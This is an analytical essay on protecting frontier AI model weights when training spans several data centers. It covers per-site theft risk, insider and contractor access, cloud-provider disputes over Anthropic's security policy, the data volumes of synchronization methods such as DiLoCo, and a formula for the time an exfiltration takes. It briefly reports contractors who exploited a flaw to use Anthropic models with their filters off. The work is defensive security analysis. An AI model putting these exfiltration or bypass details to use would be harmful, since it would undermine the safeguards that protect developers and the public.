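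Keeping the weights on fewer systems can still make each site safer, because every system that holds a copy offers another way to reach one. If each system has a 0.5 percent risk of theft per year, independently of the rest, a single site has a total risk of 2 percent from its four systems: the training cluster (including server memory), the checkpoint storage, the archive and the sample-generating cluster. The four sites in the table have 14 systems and a risk of 6.8 percent, while the frugal version has seven and a risk of 3.4 percent. These numbers are invented, as before, but they suggest that a developer could avoid a good part of the added risk without giving up any sites.

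### The copy nobody is watching

The table includes only planned copies. RAND's entry on "additional (less secure) copies" mostly covers unplanned ones: backups or researchers' working copies that the security team doesn't know about or hasn't properly secured, and copies that people keep by accident. Its examples of accidental copies include leftover training checkpoints and a researcher's copy that was supposed to be temporary.

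None of RAND's real cases involves model weights. In one, someone stole a laptop from a US Department of Veterans Affairs employee that held personal data on 17.5 million veterans and service members. In another, attackers got Uber's user data from database backups in an environment less secure than the main one. The Uber case is the closer parallel because a 12-terabyte checkpoint of the trillion-weight model is more likely to sit in a neglected storage account than on a laptop, although a 4-bit version would fit on a laptop. Large size doesn't rule out this kind of mistake. RAND also describes how Microsoft accidentally exposed 38 terabytes of confidential data in 2023, about as much as three of these checkpoints, through an access token that gave more permission than intended.

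Training across more sites probably makes forgotten copies of the weights more likely, since each site may have its own storage system, working habits and leftovers from testing. But copies can also be forgotten at a single site, and a developer with one careless research group may have more of them than a developer with four orderly sites.

### Models that are already in many places

A skeptic could reply that the extra training sites hardly matter, because a developer that sells access to a model already runs copies of it in many data centers. *CloakLM* (Jain, Go and Mahajan, 2026), a paper on protecting models that run on rented hardware, describes weights in training as "short-lived, continuously evolving" and kept within a few tightly managed clusters. By its account, a finished model stays unchanged for long periods in the memory of chips that other companies own, in many places at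 once. The paper concludes that serving is the riskier phase and leaves defenses for training to future work.

Training across several sites mainly endangers models that haven't been released yet, because a released model's weights are already held at many serving sites. Suppose that 20 data centers serve a released model, that its training sites also still hold the weights, and that each training or serving site has an independent 2 percent risk of theft per year. Going from one training site to four raises the total annual risk from 34.6 percent to 38.4 percent. Before release, when only the training sites have the weights, the same change raises the risk from 2 percent to 7.8 percent.

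Unreleased models are often the most worth stealing, because they tend to be more capable than anything on sale. The developer may also not have finished testing what they can do. RAND raises the possibility of applying strict security by default to unassessed models that might be dangerous, and every model is in that category for some time.

The lack of safeguards on an unreleased model is a weaker argument. A checkpoint from the middle of a run may not yet have been trained to refuse dangerous requests, but someone who steals a released model also escapes the developer's filters and can retrain it to stop refusing. The thief of an early checkpoint would also have to finish training it, although Rahman considers this relatively easy once the main stage of training is done.

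Training checkpoints include the optimizer state, which serving copies lack and which helps in continuing the original run. But continuing a run at frontier scale takes an enormous number of chips, so the optimizer state matters mostly if the thief is a state or a large company.

Jain and colleagues' general description of training, as taking place in a few tightly managed clusters, fits a run on one campus better than current practice as a whole, and their experiments concern serving. The description becomes less accurate with every site a developer adds. In the kind of reinforcement learning Cursor describes, the copies that generate samples are already much like serving copies, spread over two continents with an outside company involved in running them. During training, the weights in the chips change constantly, which could hinder a thief who copies them slowly from memory, because the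 pieces would come from different training steps. But a checkpoint is a fixed file, and an archived one may be kept after the model is withdrawn from the market.

### Inventories, deletion and encryption

Keeping track of copies is an early step in RAND's scheme. At SL2, a developer stores weights only on servers, never on laptops, and either prevents unauthorized copies or regularly searches its network for them. At SL3, the developer keeps the weights in a small number of centrally managed locations. Several people, including a senior executive, must approve each deliberate copy of the full weights, and at most 20 people can make one. SL3 also rules out access to the weights by any third-party service, so generating samples on another company's systems would not meet it.

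Approval of this kind suits rare events, such as opening a new data center. A run that saves a checkpoint every hour at four sites makes 96 copies a day, and no executive can consider each of them. The developer instead has to approve the process that makes the copies and set a maximum number. That works if the software stays within the limit and deletes what it should, which the developer has to check separately at every site. Scavenging idle chips is harder to reconcile with an inventory, because the list of places that hold the model changes with the supply of chips. Searches may also miss a copy that someone has converted to another format for an experiment, and they can't find a disk that has already left the building.

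Deleting a site's copies shortens the time during which it can lose the model. If four sites each have a 2 percent annual risk and all keep their copies for a year, the combined risk is 7.8 percent. If the run lasts four months and three of the sites delete everything when it ends, the risk falls to about 4 percent. This large reduction costs little, but it comes only after the run and depends on thorough deletion. RAND notes that several companies threw out hard drives without properly destroying the data. Researchers may also object, since they can't return to a deleted checkpoint.

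Encryption helps protect the copies that deletion misses. RAND expects developers at SL2 to encrypt stored weights and keep the keys in a dedicated key management system. A developer with several sites can also give each site its own key, which works only on approved machines at that site. A stolen disk or forgotten backup is then unreadable anywhere else, and one leaked key doesn't expose the checkpoints at other sites. When a site closes, the developer can destroy that site's key to make any leftover copies unreadable.

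None of this protects the weights while the chips are using them, because the chips need them unencrypted. Confidential computing, a hardware feature that keeps even the machine's owner out of a running program, helps only in part. As Jain and colleagues explain, current systems control who may read the chips' memory but do not encrypt its contents, so an attacker with physical access to the hardware could still recover the weights. The protection also fails if any machine in the job does not support it.

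Binding a key to one site also undermines one of the main reasons for having several, which is to be able to recover if one is lost. If a fire destroys a site along with its key, nobody can use the checkpoints it stored elsewhere. To prevent this, the developer has to keep a spare key at another site or encrypt some checkpoints for two sites, and anyone who can use the spare key can open those copies too.

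## Who gains access when a site is added

Every new site needs its own crew to build, guard and repair the machines that hold the weights, even when inventories and encryption help protect the copies. How much the crew adds to the risk of theft depends on what access its members have. Someone with physical access can stand next to a machine or touch it. Someone with administrative access can change how a machine or network behaves, usually from a distance. Someone with read access can read the weights themselves through an account the developer has approved for that purpose.

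Most people at a site have only physical access, and many never enter the halls where the training machines are. But RAND warns that an attacker can usually turn physical access to a system into meaningful access to its sensitive information, even if the information is encrypted, because they may tamper with a machine that will later decrypt it. An administrator who controls the system that enforces permissions may also be able to grant themselves read access.

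### The people a site needs

The table shows a plausible division of access at a site that holds weights. Companies differ, so a developer would have to check the table against its actual keys and accounts.

| Group | Physical access | Administrative access | Read access | When the developer adds a site |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hardware technicians | The training machines | Usually only diagnostic tools | No | A new crew |
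| Guards | Most of the building | Sometimes locks and cameras | No | A new crew |
| Construction and cooling contractors | The building, and the halls during some work | Sometimes power and cooling controls | No | New crews, largest during construction |
| Equipment vendors | Machines under repair | Sometimes remote support and updates | Not normally | More visits, often by the same companies |
| Fiber carriers | Cables and equipment between sites | Their own equipment | No, if the traffic is encrypted | More people for each new link |
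| Network engineers | Occasional | Switches and routers | Not by design | Mostly the same central team |
| Cloud administrators | Rarely any | Servers and storage | Sometimes, by changing permissions | The same team, unless another company runs the site |
| Researchers and training engineers | None needed | Training jobs | Some of them | The same central team |

Among the local staff, technicians probably pose the greatest security risk, because they repair the training machines every day and so have an ordinary reason to open them. Guards can go almost anywhere but have no such reason.

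Researchers don't need to move to a new site. Thiergart, who co-leads a cross-industry group working toward SL5, thinks it would be extremely hard to get frontier engineers to live near data centers in the desert (*Security*, talk, 2025). They work on the machines remotely, so the number of people with read access doesn't grow with the number of sites. But every site must then accept remote connections from the people whose accounts are most worth stealing.

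### How many people that makes

Microsoft's *Datacenter jobs fact sheet* (2021) put the average campus at 300 to 400 jobs per year, depending on its size and the construction under way, and counted more than 27 types of job in running a data center. The newer AI sites are larger. Microsoft (2025) expected its first facility in Mount Pleasant, Wisconsin, to need about 500 full-time employees and contractors by the end of 2026. By June it already had nearly 550 employees there and was still hiring.

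Many more people build a site than run it. Microsoft says nearly 10,000 construction workers contributed to the first facility over two years. Most of them would have left before any weights arrived, but a second facility immediately beside the first should be finished in 2028, so building crews will work next to a running facility for about two years. Microsoft's *Local benefits of AI infrastructure in Wisconsin* estimates that AI campuses in the state, including Meta's and one by Oracle and Vantage, will support over 6,000 construction jobs a year. With so much work in one state, some contractors may well serve competing companies.

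The Wisconsin figures also seem to weaken the objection that one large campus needs as many people as several small ones. The first facility needed 550 full-time employees, and Microsoft expects the second to add about 250, bringing the total to about 800. Epoch AI projects that the site will have about six times as much computing power by 2028. Some of that increase may come from a further expansion, for which Microsoft expects hundreds more jobs, but staffing still seems to grow much more slowly than computing power. If that holds elsewhere, enlarging a campus exposes the weights to fewer new people than opening another one would.

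The type of access matters, as an example shows in which every number except the 550 is invented. Suppose that 100 of a site's 550 employees can touch the training machines, and that the developer has 60 central administrators and 40 people with read access. Each person has a small chance per year of enabling a theft, whether through malice, pressure or a mistake. RAND notes that a large portion of insider risk comes from people who mean no harm.

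| Most useful access | People, one site | People, five sites | Chance per person per year | Risk, one site | Risk, five sites |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Physical | 100 | 500 | 1 in 50,000 | 0.2% | 1.0% |
| Administrative | 60 | 60 | 1 in 10,000 | 0.6% | 0.6% |
| Read | 40 | 40 | 1 in 4,000 | 1.0% | 1.0% |
| Total | 200 | 600 | | 1.8% | 2.6% |

Going from one site to five triples the number of people with access but raises the risk from insiders by less than half. If a second company runs some of the sites and brings 60 administrators of its own, the risk rises to 3.1 percent. The result depends heavily on how much a technician can do with a machine. If technicians were as dangerous as administrators, the same expansion would raise the risk from 2.6 to 6.4 percent. A developer with many sites therefore benefits greatly from preventing technicians from turning physical access into anything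 more.

### How many should be able to read the weights

RAND's experts were split over whether the number of people authorized to access the weights has to fall to the low tens. One reason to keep the number so small is that outsiders can easily recruit employees. RAND points out that recruiters can hide whom they work for. They can claim to share an employee's ideals, so loyalty to the company protects it less than managers might hope. A security team can also get to know 20 people better than it can 500.

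The main argument against the stricter view is that it would harm research. Thiergart thinks the extreme compartmentalization of many government programs would reduce AI developers' productivity too much, and that US security clearances take too long for the industry. Practice was also far from the stricter view in May 2025, when she said some weights were still on researchers' own hardware and laptops.

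RAND's benchmark for SL3 falls between the two camps. It allows at most 100 people to run their own code on the weights with limited output, 50 to work with the weights directly on an isolated network, and 20 to copy them. Only the limit on copying is near the low tens.

Much of the disagreement goes away if people can do their work without being able to copy the model. RAND describes three kinds of restricted interface:

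- Approved functions let users do particular things, such as send text to the model and receive its answer, or train it further without seeing the weights. The security team has to check that nobody can abuse these functions to extract the model.
- A secure environment lets researchers run any code they like but limits how much output they may take away. RAND's example is a quota of 1 gigabyte a month for each of 50 accounts. At that rate, one person would need about 42 years to take a 500-gigabyte version of the trillion-weight model, and all 50 working together would need ten months.
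- An isolated room lets engineers use the weights freely on computers with no outside connection, provided that no storage devices enter or leave.

Anthropic (2026) lists similar measures among security plans from October 2024. They include research tools without direct access to the weights, and temporary permissions that require a stated reason and a colleague's approval. Such interfaces take work to build, however. RAND notes that popular software for debugging models and studying their internals gives users full access to the weights, so it fits none of the three designs. The isolated room also works poorly for a developer with distant sites, because engineers have to be in the room.

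Restricted interfaces limit what people can do through approved accounts. They don't stop a technician who opens a machine, and they do little to stop an administrator who controls the server running the interface, unless the hardware itself locks administrators out. In the example above, halving the number of people with read access lowers the risk by 0.5 percentage points, while adding technicians at four new sites raises it by 0.8 points. A developer could therefore satisfy the strictest of RAND's experts and still face a higher risk after expanding.

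### When another company runs the site

A developer that rents a site has less control over who works there. OpenAI may soon face this problem with both Microsoft, at the Fairwater sites, and SB Energy, though neither arrangement shows that a single training run will span both companies' sites. Cursor already faces the same problem with sample generation through its partnership with Fireworks AI.

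Habryka (2025), in *Anthropic is (probably) not meeting its RSP security commitments*, argues that the security of a developer's weights is at most as good as that of its compute providers, the companies whose machines it uses. The RSP is Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy, which sets out how the company manages severe risks from its models. The argument goes as follows:

1. Anthropic has promised strong protection against several kinds of attacker, including corporate espionage teams.
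2. Its Claude models are available in many Amazon, Google and Microsoft cloud regions, so the weights are probably in many of those companies' data centers.
3. If a senior executive at one of these companies approved a theft, its espionage team would have almost unlimited physical access to the machines.
4. A competent team with such access could extract the weights, so Anthropic is probably not keeping its promise.

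The version of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* in force when Habryka wrote included corporate espionage teams in the ASL-3 security standard at issue. But a footnote excluded "sophisticated insiders", meaning insiders who have or can request access to systems that process the weights. Before Anthropic widened this exception in May 2025, it explicitly excluded only highly sophisticated insiders working for a state.

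Jason Clinton, Anthropic's deputy chief information security officer, replied that the company applies ASL-3 protections in all its deployment environments and makes no exception for cloud providers. According to Habryka, Clinton later said that the May change addressed the complaint. Clinton's colleague Holden Karnofsky said that the threat Habryka described was outside the policy's scope. He also doubted that these companies have teams whose job is to steal from partners. Habryka estimated about a 50 percent chance that at least one of the three companies has a team capable of such a theft, but only about a 6 percent chance that any of them would consider an attempt worth the risk within the next year.

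The two also disagreed about who counts as an insider. Habryka estimated that Karnofsky's reading would cover 2,000 to 3,000 people, while he and those he had asked expected 50 to 100. Karnofsky doubted that thousands of people at partner companies had authorized access to the weights. Habryka answered that the footnote covers access to the systems that process weights, which a data center executive has without being authorized to read the weights themselves. Karnofsky was counting people with read access, while Habryka included everyone with physical or administrative access.

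Karnofsky promised to press for a clarification, but the next major revision took a different approach. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), which took effect in February, keeps the existing ASL-3 protections but no longer prescribes fixed lists of controls for more capable models. For models that could greatly speed up research, it recommends that developers across the industry show that even insiders with the highest level of access could not use them to cause a catastrophe. The recommendation mentions contractors and a company's own chief executive but doesn't specify whether a cloud provider's staff count as insiders. Anthropic can't commit to following these recommendations unilaterally. Its summaries of three later updates, from April and May 2026, mention no change on this point.

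Whatever the policy required, Habryka is right that a developer can't keep its weights safer than the buildings they are in, at least until hardware can protect them from the people who run those buildings. But his evidence concerns finished models in ordinary cloud data centers. A training campus may have a single customer with enough bargaining power to demand its own halls, cameras and access records. RAND's SL3 benchmark requires any supplier that could reach sensitive material to match the developer's own security. At SL4, RAND suspects that standard cloud service won't be enough, and rules out any cloud arrangement without at least a separate room for the developer's machines. A developer that trains with three providers has to negotiate these terms with each, and the provider that concedes least limits how secure the weights can be.

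### Breaches through contractors

The best-known breach of this kind happened in 2013, when attackers entered the network of the US retail chain Target through its heating and air-conditioning systems, which an outside contractor serviced. They exposed the financial information of 110 million customers. According to RAND, national security experts consider such low-tech infrastructure full of weaknesses. Attackers similarly used a login stolen from a subcontractor to reach tens of millions of records at the US government's personnel office.

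A data center for AI training depends even more on cooling than a shop does, and its contractors may want remote access so that they can respond quickly to faults. As in the Target breach, a supplier with no interest in the valuable data can still provide a way into the network. The rest of the attack would be harder to repeat. A careful developer keeps building controls on a separate network from the training machines, so an attacker with a stolen contractor account would still have to get from one network to the other, and then copy out a model far larger than Target's customer records.

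A recent case at Anthropic shows that contractors can exceed their permissions. The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off* describes how a few workers at data-labeling companies exploited a flaw to obtain a key for querying Anthropic's models. They used models outside their assigned work, including Mythos Preview, one of the company's most capable. This access lasted several weeks, until an outside tip led Anthropic to close it. The workers were able to use the models, but nobody took any weights or breached the core network. However, these workers were remote users, and a cooling engineer inside a data center starts much closer to the machines.

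The number of such contractors matters even if each one is unlikely to cause a theft. Suppose 20 outside companies have accounts on part of a site's network, and each has a 1 percent chance per year of having its login stolen. The chance that at least one login is stolen in a year is 18 percent. If one in 50 stolen logins lets an attacker reach the weights, the site's annual risk from contractors is 0.4 percent. For five such sites with 100 different contractors in total, it is 2 percent. Using the same 20 companies everywhere would give the developer fewer suppliers to check, but one stolen login might then open all five sites.

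## How much data the links between sites must carry

The amount of data that links between training sites must carry depends mostly on how the sites synchronize. For the trillion-weight model in the earlier examples, a site can send from under 1 terabyte to about 17,000 terabytes a day. Stolen weights totaling 2 terabytes are much harder to notice among 17,000 terabytes of traffic than among 10.

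### Averaging gradients around a ring

In ordinary data-parallel training, the sites average their gradients after every step. If each site sent its whole gradient to all the others, then with N sites each would send N − 1 gradients per step. A method called ring all-reduce produces the same average with much less traffic. Suppose that sites A, B, C and D form a ring in which each sends data only to the next, and that each cuts its gradient into four equal parts:

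1. Each site sends a different part to its neighbor. A sends part 1 to B, B sends part 2 to C, and so on.
2. The neighbor adds its own numbers for that part and passes the sum on. After three rounds, each site holds the complete sum for one part.
3. The sites pass the finished sums around the ring. After three more rounds, every site has all four, and it divides them by four to get the average.

Each site has now sent six quarters of a gradient, or 1.5 times the gradient's size. In general there are 2(N − 1) rounds, and a site sends one Nth of the gradient in each, so the volume it sends per step is

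V = 2(N − 1)/N × G,

where G is the size of the gradient. If the exchange has to finish within t seconds, the site needs an outgoing capacity of V/t.

The amount each site in the ring sends, V, equals G for two sites and 1.5 G for four, and stays below 2 G for any number of sites. The total over all links keeps growing as sites are added. The simulations in *Decoupled DiLoCo for Resilient Distributed Pre-training* follow the formula closely. For a model of 5 billion weights and one-second steps, data-parallel training over two data centers needed 104 gigabits per second (Gbps) to keep the chips computing 90 percent of the time. Over eight data centers it needed 183 Gbps, about 1.75 times as much.

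For a model with a trillion weights, the gradient is 2 terabytes at 2 bytes per number. With two sites, each site sends exactly that much per step. If a step takes 10 seconds, there are 8,640 steps in a day, so each site sends about 17 petabytes a day and receives the same amount. Halving the step time would double the daily volume.

Spread evenly over the day, this is 1.6 terabits per second (Tbps) each way. If the chips stand idle during the exchange, the developer will want the exchange to be short, so the link needs more capacity. Finishing in half a second takes 32 Tbps. Patel and colleagues put typical long-distance systems at 20 to 60 Tbps per pair of fibers, so a single pair might be enough.

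### Ten gigawatts over 23 sites

The most detailed public plan for synchronous training on a much larger scale is Epoch AI's *Could decentralized training solve AI’s power problem?* Data centers would sit beside 23 existing gas power plants in the eastern United States, each with roughly 300 to 800 megawatts to spare. A 4,800-kilometer ring of fiber would connect them into a 10-gigawatt cluster. It would train a model of 72 trillion weights, of which 4 trillion are active for any one token, on 2,000 trillion tokens. That would take about 100 times as much computing as training Grok 4.

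The sites have about 250 milliseconds to synchronize for each update. Epoch AI estimates that batches stop being efficient above about 1.1 billion tokens. Dividing the training data into batches of that size gives about 1.8 million updates, so a 100-day run leaves 4.8 seconds for each. The plan allows synchronization to add at most 5 percent to that time.

Light takes 24 milliseconds to travel the length of the network. The gradient, at 16 bits per weight, is about 1.15 petabits (144 terabytes), which takes about 190 milliseconds to send over a link of 6 petabits per second (Pbps). The whole exchange therefore takes around 220 milliseconds, which fits the time budget. The MAREA cable under the Atlantic carries 0.2 Pbps, a thirtieth of that link's capacity.

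In Epoch AI's ring, data travels in both directions at once. Each one-way link carries (N − 1)/N of the gradient, half as much as in a one-way ring, but each site sends on two links, so it sends the same total. By the formula, each site sends 275 terabytes per update. At 18,000 updates a day, that is nearly 5 million terabytes daily, almost 300 times the volume in the two-site example.

Such a network would cost little compared with the data centers it connects. Epoch AI estimates $290 million for the fiber and $120 million for the switches, or $410 million in total. Building the data centers would cost about $90 billion, and the servers another $150 billion. Most of the fiber's cost is digging, at about $53,000 per kilometer, while the 120 fiber pairs needed for 6 Pbps add less than $7,000 per kilometer. The total excludes amplifiers, which Epoch AI estimates would add less than $5 million.

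Some of the plan's assumptions are deliberately pessimistic. It assumes that the chips sit idle during synchronization, although in practice they could start sending the first gradients while still calculating the rest. It also assumes that the run consists entirely of pretraining, the main stage in which a model learns to predict text, although much of a real cluster's work would be easier to spread across sites. But the plan also assumes that the power plants are available, which Epoch AI thinks is unlikely for these particular plants, and it does not account for the cost of permitting delays across several states. Epoch AI expects companies to prefer a single large campus for as long as they can find enough power for one.

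In 2024, Patel and colleagues forecast somewhat smaller links of 5 Pbps between campuses in one region and 1 Pbps between regions. They calculated that a 100-trillion-weight model, which takes up 400 terabytes at 4 bytes per weight, would cross a link within a region in 0.64 seconds. Crossing a link between regions would take 3.2 seconds, too slow to repeat every few seconds without leaving the chips idle much of the time. They expected distance to be the harder limit in the long run, since extra fibers in a trench cost little, but added that laying fiber takes time.

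### A test over 1,000 kilometers

NVIDIA has tested synchronous training over a real long-distance link. It trained Nemotron-4, a model with 340 billion weights, on 3,072 chips, first in one data center in Chicago and then split equally between Chicago and Ashburn, Virginia, about 1,000 kilometers away. Data took 21 milliseconds to make the round trip between the sites. The split run kept over 96 percent of the single-site speed, and the chips reached 49 percent of their theoretical peak, down from 51 percent.

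The test averaged gradients in three stages, a method called hierarchical all-reduce. The chips in each data center first added up their gradients, leaving each chip with the sum for a different part. The data centers then exchanged these sums and added them. Last, the chips in each data center shared the results among themselves. So the long link carried one combined gradient from each side instead of thousands. The software also sent the data in small chunks while the chips were still computing, which hid most of the delay.

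NVIDIA has an interest in the result because it sells the chips and wrote the software. It doesn't give the capacity of the link, and 1,536 chips per site is tiny by frontier standards. Still, the result makes it hard to argue that distance alone prevents synchronous training over several sites. At 2 bytes per weight, each site would have sent 680 gigabytes at every step, so the method makes heavy traffic tolerable but does little to reduce it.

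### Training apart and synchronizing rarely

Low-communication training reduces traffic between sites by synchronizing them less often. Kryś and colleagues give the example of a batch that takes 4 seconds to process and a synchronization that takes 60 seconds over the public internet. If the sites synchronize after every batch, the chips spend only 6.25 percent of their time computing. If they synchronize after every 500 batches, the chips spend over 97 percent of their time computing. However, copies of the model diverge when trained separately, and simply averaging them now and then can badly harm the model.

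DiLoCo deals with this by using two optimizers, one inside each site and one for the shared model:

1. Every site starts from the same shared weights, θ.
2. Each site trains alone on its own data for H steps with AdamW, a variant of Adam, and ends up with its own weights, θᵢ.
3. Each site subtracts to get Δᵢ = θ − θᵢ, called the outer gradient, which records how far each weight has moved and in which direction.
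4. The sites average their outer gradients. This is the only stage that uses the inter-site link.
5. The second optimizer uses the average to update the shared weights. It has momentum, meaning that it keeps moving partly in the direction of its previous updates. All sites then start again from the result.

An outer gradient has one number per weight, so each exchange is as large as in data-parallel training, but exchanges happen less often. *DiLoCo* (Douillard, Feng and colleagues, 2023) tested this approach on a model of 150 million weights, with eight workers (groups of chips standing in for sites) and an exchange interval of H = 500. The model reached a perplexity of 15.02, slightly better than the 15.30 of synchronous training with the same amount of computing. A replication, *OpenDiLoCo* (2024), found DiLoCo slightly worse than synchronous training, with a perplexity of 13.73 against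 13.68, and less efficient early in the run. Performance also eventually suffers as the interval grows. In the 2023 experiments, perplexity was 2.9 percent higher with H = 1,000 than with H = 50.

The original DiLoCo method leaves the link idle for hundreds of steps and then sends everything at once. *Streaming DiLoCo with overlapping communication* (Douillard, Donchev and colleagues, 2025) changes this method in three ways. Workers synchronize only a few layers of the model at a time, which cut the peak load by a factor of eight in a 24-layer model. They keep training while the data is in transit. They also round each number in the outer gradient to 4 bits before sending it, though the receiver adds the numbers at full precision.

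With a model of 1 billion weights, 25 billion training tokens and H = 100, the streaming version exchanged 1.1 terabytes over the whole run, compared with 441 terabytes for data-parallel training. The final loss (prediction error) was practically the same, at 2.66 for the streaming version and 2.67 for data-parallel training. The streaming version matched or slightly beat data-parallel training on two of the three benchmarks, but its accuracy on the third, a set of grade-school science questions, was 2 percentage points lower.

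In the two-site example, synchronizing every 500 steps means about 17 exchanges a day. At 4 bits per weight, each site sends half a terabyte per exchange, or about 8.6 terabytes a day, which a courier could carry on a few drives. The average rate falls by a factor of 2,000, from 1.6 Tbps to 0.8 Gbps, because each site sends data 500 times less often and uses a quarter as many bits per weight. Both settings come from experiments with models at least a thousand times smaller, so the example shows what the method might achieve at this size and doesn't describe a known run.

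### When the sites stop waiting for each other

In Streaming DiLoCo, every site still has to wait for the slowest. Google's Decoupled DiLoCo removes that requirement through its syncer, the central program that merges the learners' results. The syncer can go ahead once a minimum number of learners have reported, and that minimum can be one. It then waits briefly for others if this won't delay training. It gives more weight to learners that have processed more tokens, and sends the merged result back while the learners continue working.

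The experiments in *Decoupled DiLoCo for Resilient Distributed Pre-training* divided the model into 24 fragments and synchronized one at each step. Learners send the weights themselves to the syncer, which calculates the outer gradients. Each learner therefore sends out a complete copy of its model every 24 steps. With a trillion weights at 2 bytes each, 10-second steps and one learner per site, each site would send 720 terabytes a day.

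Whether all of this crosses the inter-site link depends on where the developer puts the syncer, which runs on several machines divided into one group per learner. If each group is at the same site as its learner, the weights stay at that site and only outer gradients need to cross the link. At 4 bits per number, those gradients would total 180 terabytes a day. Each recovery of a failed learner adds at least 6 terabytes.

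Douillard reports that data-parallel training over eight data centers needs 198 Gbps, while Decoupled DiLoCo needs 0.84 Gbps. These figures come from simulations of the 5-billion-weight model, with 4-bit outer gradients and chips that compute 95 percent of the time. In the real test across the United States, Decoupled DiLoCo ran more than 20 times faster than conventional synchronization. The technical paper calls that comparison "somewhat contrived" because the conventional run had no extra bandwidth reserved for it, which a large project would have arranged.

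The newsletter Import AI (2025) describes DiLoCoX, a variant of DiLoCo that can pretrain a model of 107 billion weights over links of only 1 Gbps. It ran 357 times faster than plain all-reduce, mostly because plain all-reduce performs so badly on such a slow link. *Factored Gossip DiLoCo* argues that DiLoCo's occasional exchanges are still large and easily held up by one slow worker. Its method requires only approximate agreement among workers, so part of the exchange can take place without interrupting training.

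### What the saving costs in model quality

The measured drop in model quality is small and shrinks as models grow. In *Communication-Efficient Language Model Training Scales Reliably and Robustly*, Charles, Teston and colleagues (2025) trained models of 35 million to 2.4 billion weights with H = 30. With eight copies, DiLoCo's loss was 3.9 percent higher than that of data-parallel training for the smallest model and 1.1 percent higher for the largest. With two copies, its loss went from 0.7 percent higher to 0.1 percent lower. DiLoCo also did better than data-parallel training in test runs with 4 and 10 billion weights, as expected from the trend.

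Part of that advantage comes from DiLoCo's second optimizer, which helps even without splitting the run. Charles and colleagues also tried DiLoCo with a single copy of the model, which saves no traffic, and it beat data-parallel training at every model size. Compared with this single-copy version, the largest model was about 0.3 percent worse with two copies and 1.5 percent worse with eight. Splitting the run therefore slightly lowers quality for a developer that could use the second optimizer on one site.

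Compression to 4 bits seems to do little harm to model quality. In the Decoupled DiLoCo experiments it raised the loss by 0.09 percent, while compression to 2 bits raised it by 32 percent. Average benchmark accuracy was 64.1 percent, compared with 64.4 percent for the conventional method. But the largest models in the main quality comparisons had only 9 billion weights, and the team acknowledges that Acker and colleagues' version of DiLoCo did worse than data-parallel training.

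Rahman's simulator, released in May 2026, extrapolates from such experiments to larger models. It multiplies the computing a run performs by an efficiency factor η, to estimate how much computing in one place would do the same job. In its basic form,

η = η_H × η_comp × η_rep.

The first factor, η_H = 1 − α log₁₀ H, accounts for the interval H between synchronizations. α is about 0.05 for a model of 250 billion weights and falls as models grow, so at H = 500 the factor is about 0.87 for a model of that size. The second factor, for compression, is 0.99 by default. The third, for drift between copies, usually matters most and ranges from 0.15 to 0.90. A fourth applies if the developer also splits the model between sites. In Rahman's examples, overall efficiency is 80 percent for two copies of a 91-billion-weight model and 37 percent for 34 copies of a 160-billion-weight model.

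Rahman warns that the factors come from experiments with at most 16 billion weights and 16 copies, and the estimates are usually pessimistic beyond that range. The simulator's most recent test was against Covenant-72B, a real model with 72.7 billion weights. Its chips spent 94.5 percent of their time computing, and its developers compressed the exchanged data by a factor of 146 with negligible loss of quality, whereas the simulator had previously assumed a factor of 16. If the two sites in the example compressed data by a factor of 146 and exchanged it every 500 steps, each would send less than half a terabyte a day, but nobody knows whether doing both at once would reduce the model's quality.

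A rich developer might still choose the heavy traffic because the network costs far less than the sites it connects. At Epoch AI's prices, the buildings and servers in the 23-site plan cost about 240 billion dollars, so losing even 1 percent of their useful work wastes 2.4 billion, almost six times the cost of the network. A developer that already has the fiber has little reason to accept any loss of quality in its main pretraining run. Low-communication training is more attractive where good links don't exist yet, where sites join only for short periods, or where failures are so frequent that waiting for every site wastes too much computing time. For two well-connected campuses, petabytes a day seems the safer assumption.

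### Weights out, samples back

In pretraining, about as much data leaves each site as enters it. In reinforcement learning, the traffic can be very lopsided. If one site trains the model and another only generates samples, the training site sends out new weights and gets back text and scores. The sites also exchange data less often than in pretraining. Kryś and colleagues note that the model may run a thousand times to generate text for each time the system works backward through it to update the weights.

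Suppose, with invented figures, that the training site updates a trillion weights every five minutes and each time sends all of them, at 2 bytes per weight, to a second site that generates samples. That makes 288 updates and 576 terabytes a day. If the second site generates 100 million tokens per update and sends back 8 bytes for each, it returns only 0.23 terabytes a day, about 1/2,500 as much. Sending only the changed weights, as Cursor did, would reduce the outgoing volume. Each additional sample-generating site would increase it, because the training site has to send weights to every such site.

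The types of traffic also differ in how directly they expose the model. A gradient is as large as the model, but recording one would not provide a working copy. The same is true of an outer gradient, which contains only the change in the weights. A full update for sample generation contains all the weights, so someone who recorded it could run the model.

The table compares the methods for two sites and a trillion weights. The pretraining rows assume 10-second steps, and the reinforcement-learning rows use the invented figures above. The last column converts each data volume into the equivalent number of 2-terabyte copies of the model. If a thief needs only 4 bits per weight, that number is four times as high.

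| Method | What one site sends | Volume per day | Equivalent full copies per day |
|---|---|---|---|
| Data-parallel training, every step | Gradients, 16-bit | 17,280 TB | 8,640 |
| Decoupled DiLoCo, 24-step cycle, syncer at another site | Weights, 16-bit | 720 TB | 360 |
| Decoupled DiLoCo, 24-step cycle, syncer machines at each site | Outer gradients, 4-bit | 180 TB | 90 |
| Streaming DiLoCo, every 100 steps | Outer gradients, 4-bit | 43 TB | 22 |
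| DiLoCo, every 500 steps | Outer gradients, 16-bit | 35 TB | 17 |
| DiLoCo, every 500 steps | Outer gradients, 4-bit | 8.6 TB | 4.3 |
| DiLoCo, every 500 steps, compressed 146-fold | Compressed outer gradients | Under 0.5 TB | Under 0.25 |
| Reinforcement learning, from the training site | Weights, 16-bit | 576 TB | 288 |
| Reinforcement learning, from the sample-generating site | Samples and scores | 0.23 TB | 0.1 |

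## Why a cap on outgoing data stops protecting the weights

A cap on outgoing data protects model weights best at a site that sends out little more than text. Little of that protection remains once the site also has to synchronize with other sites. A simple formula gives the amount of protection in each case.

### How long a theft takes

The time needed to steal a model over a capped connection is

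T = M / (k × B × f),

where M is the size of the model and B is the amount of data that may leave per day. The thief can use only a share f of B without giving the theft away, because legitimate traffic needs the rest. The compression factor k is how many times smaller the thief can make the model before sending it.

In the earlier example of a 2-terabyte model and a cap of 20 gigabytes a day, T is 100 days only if the thief uses the whole allowance and compresses nothing. Cutting each weight from 16 bits to 4 makes k equal to 4 and reduces T to 25 days. With the same compression but only a tenth of the allowance, T is 250 days.

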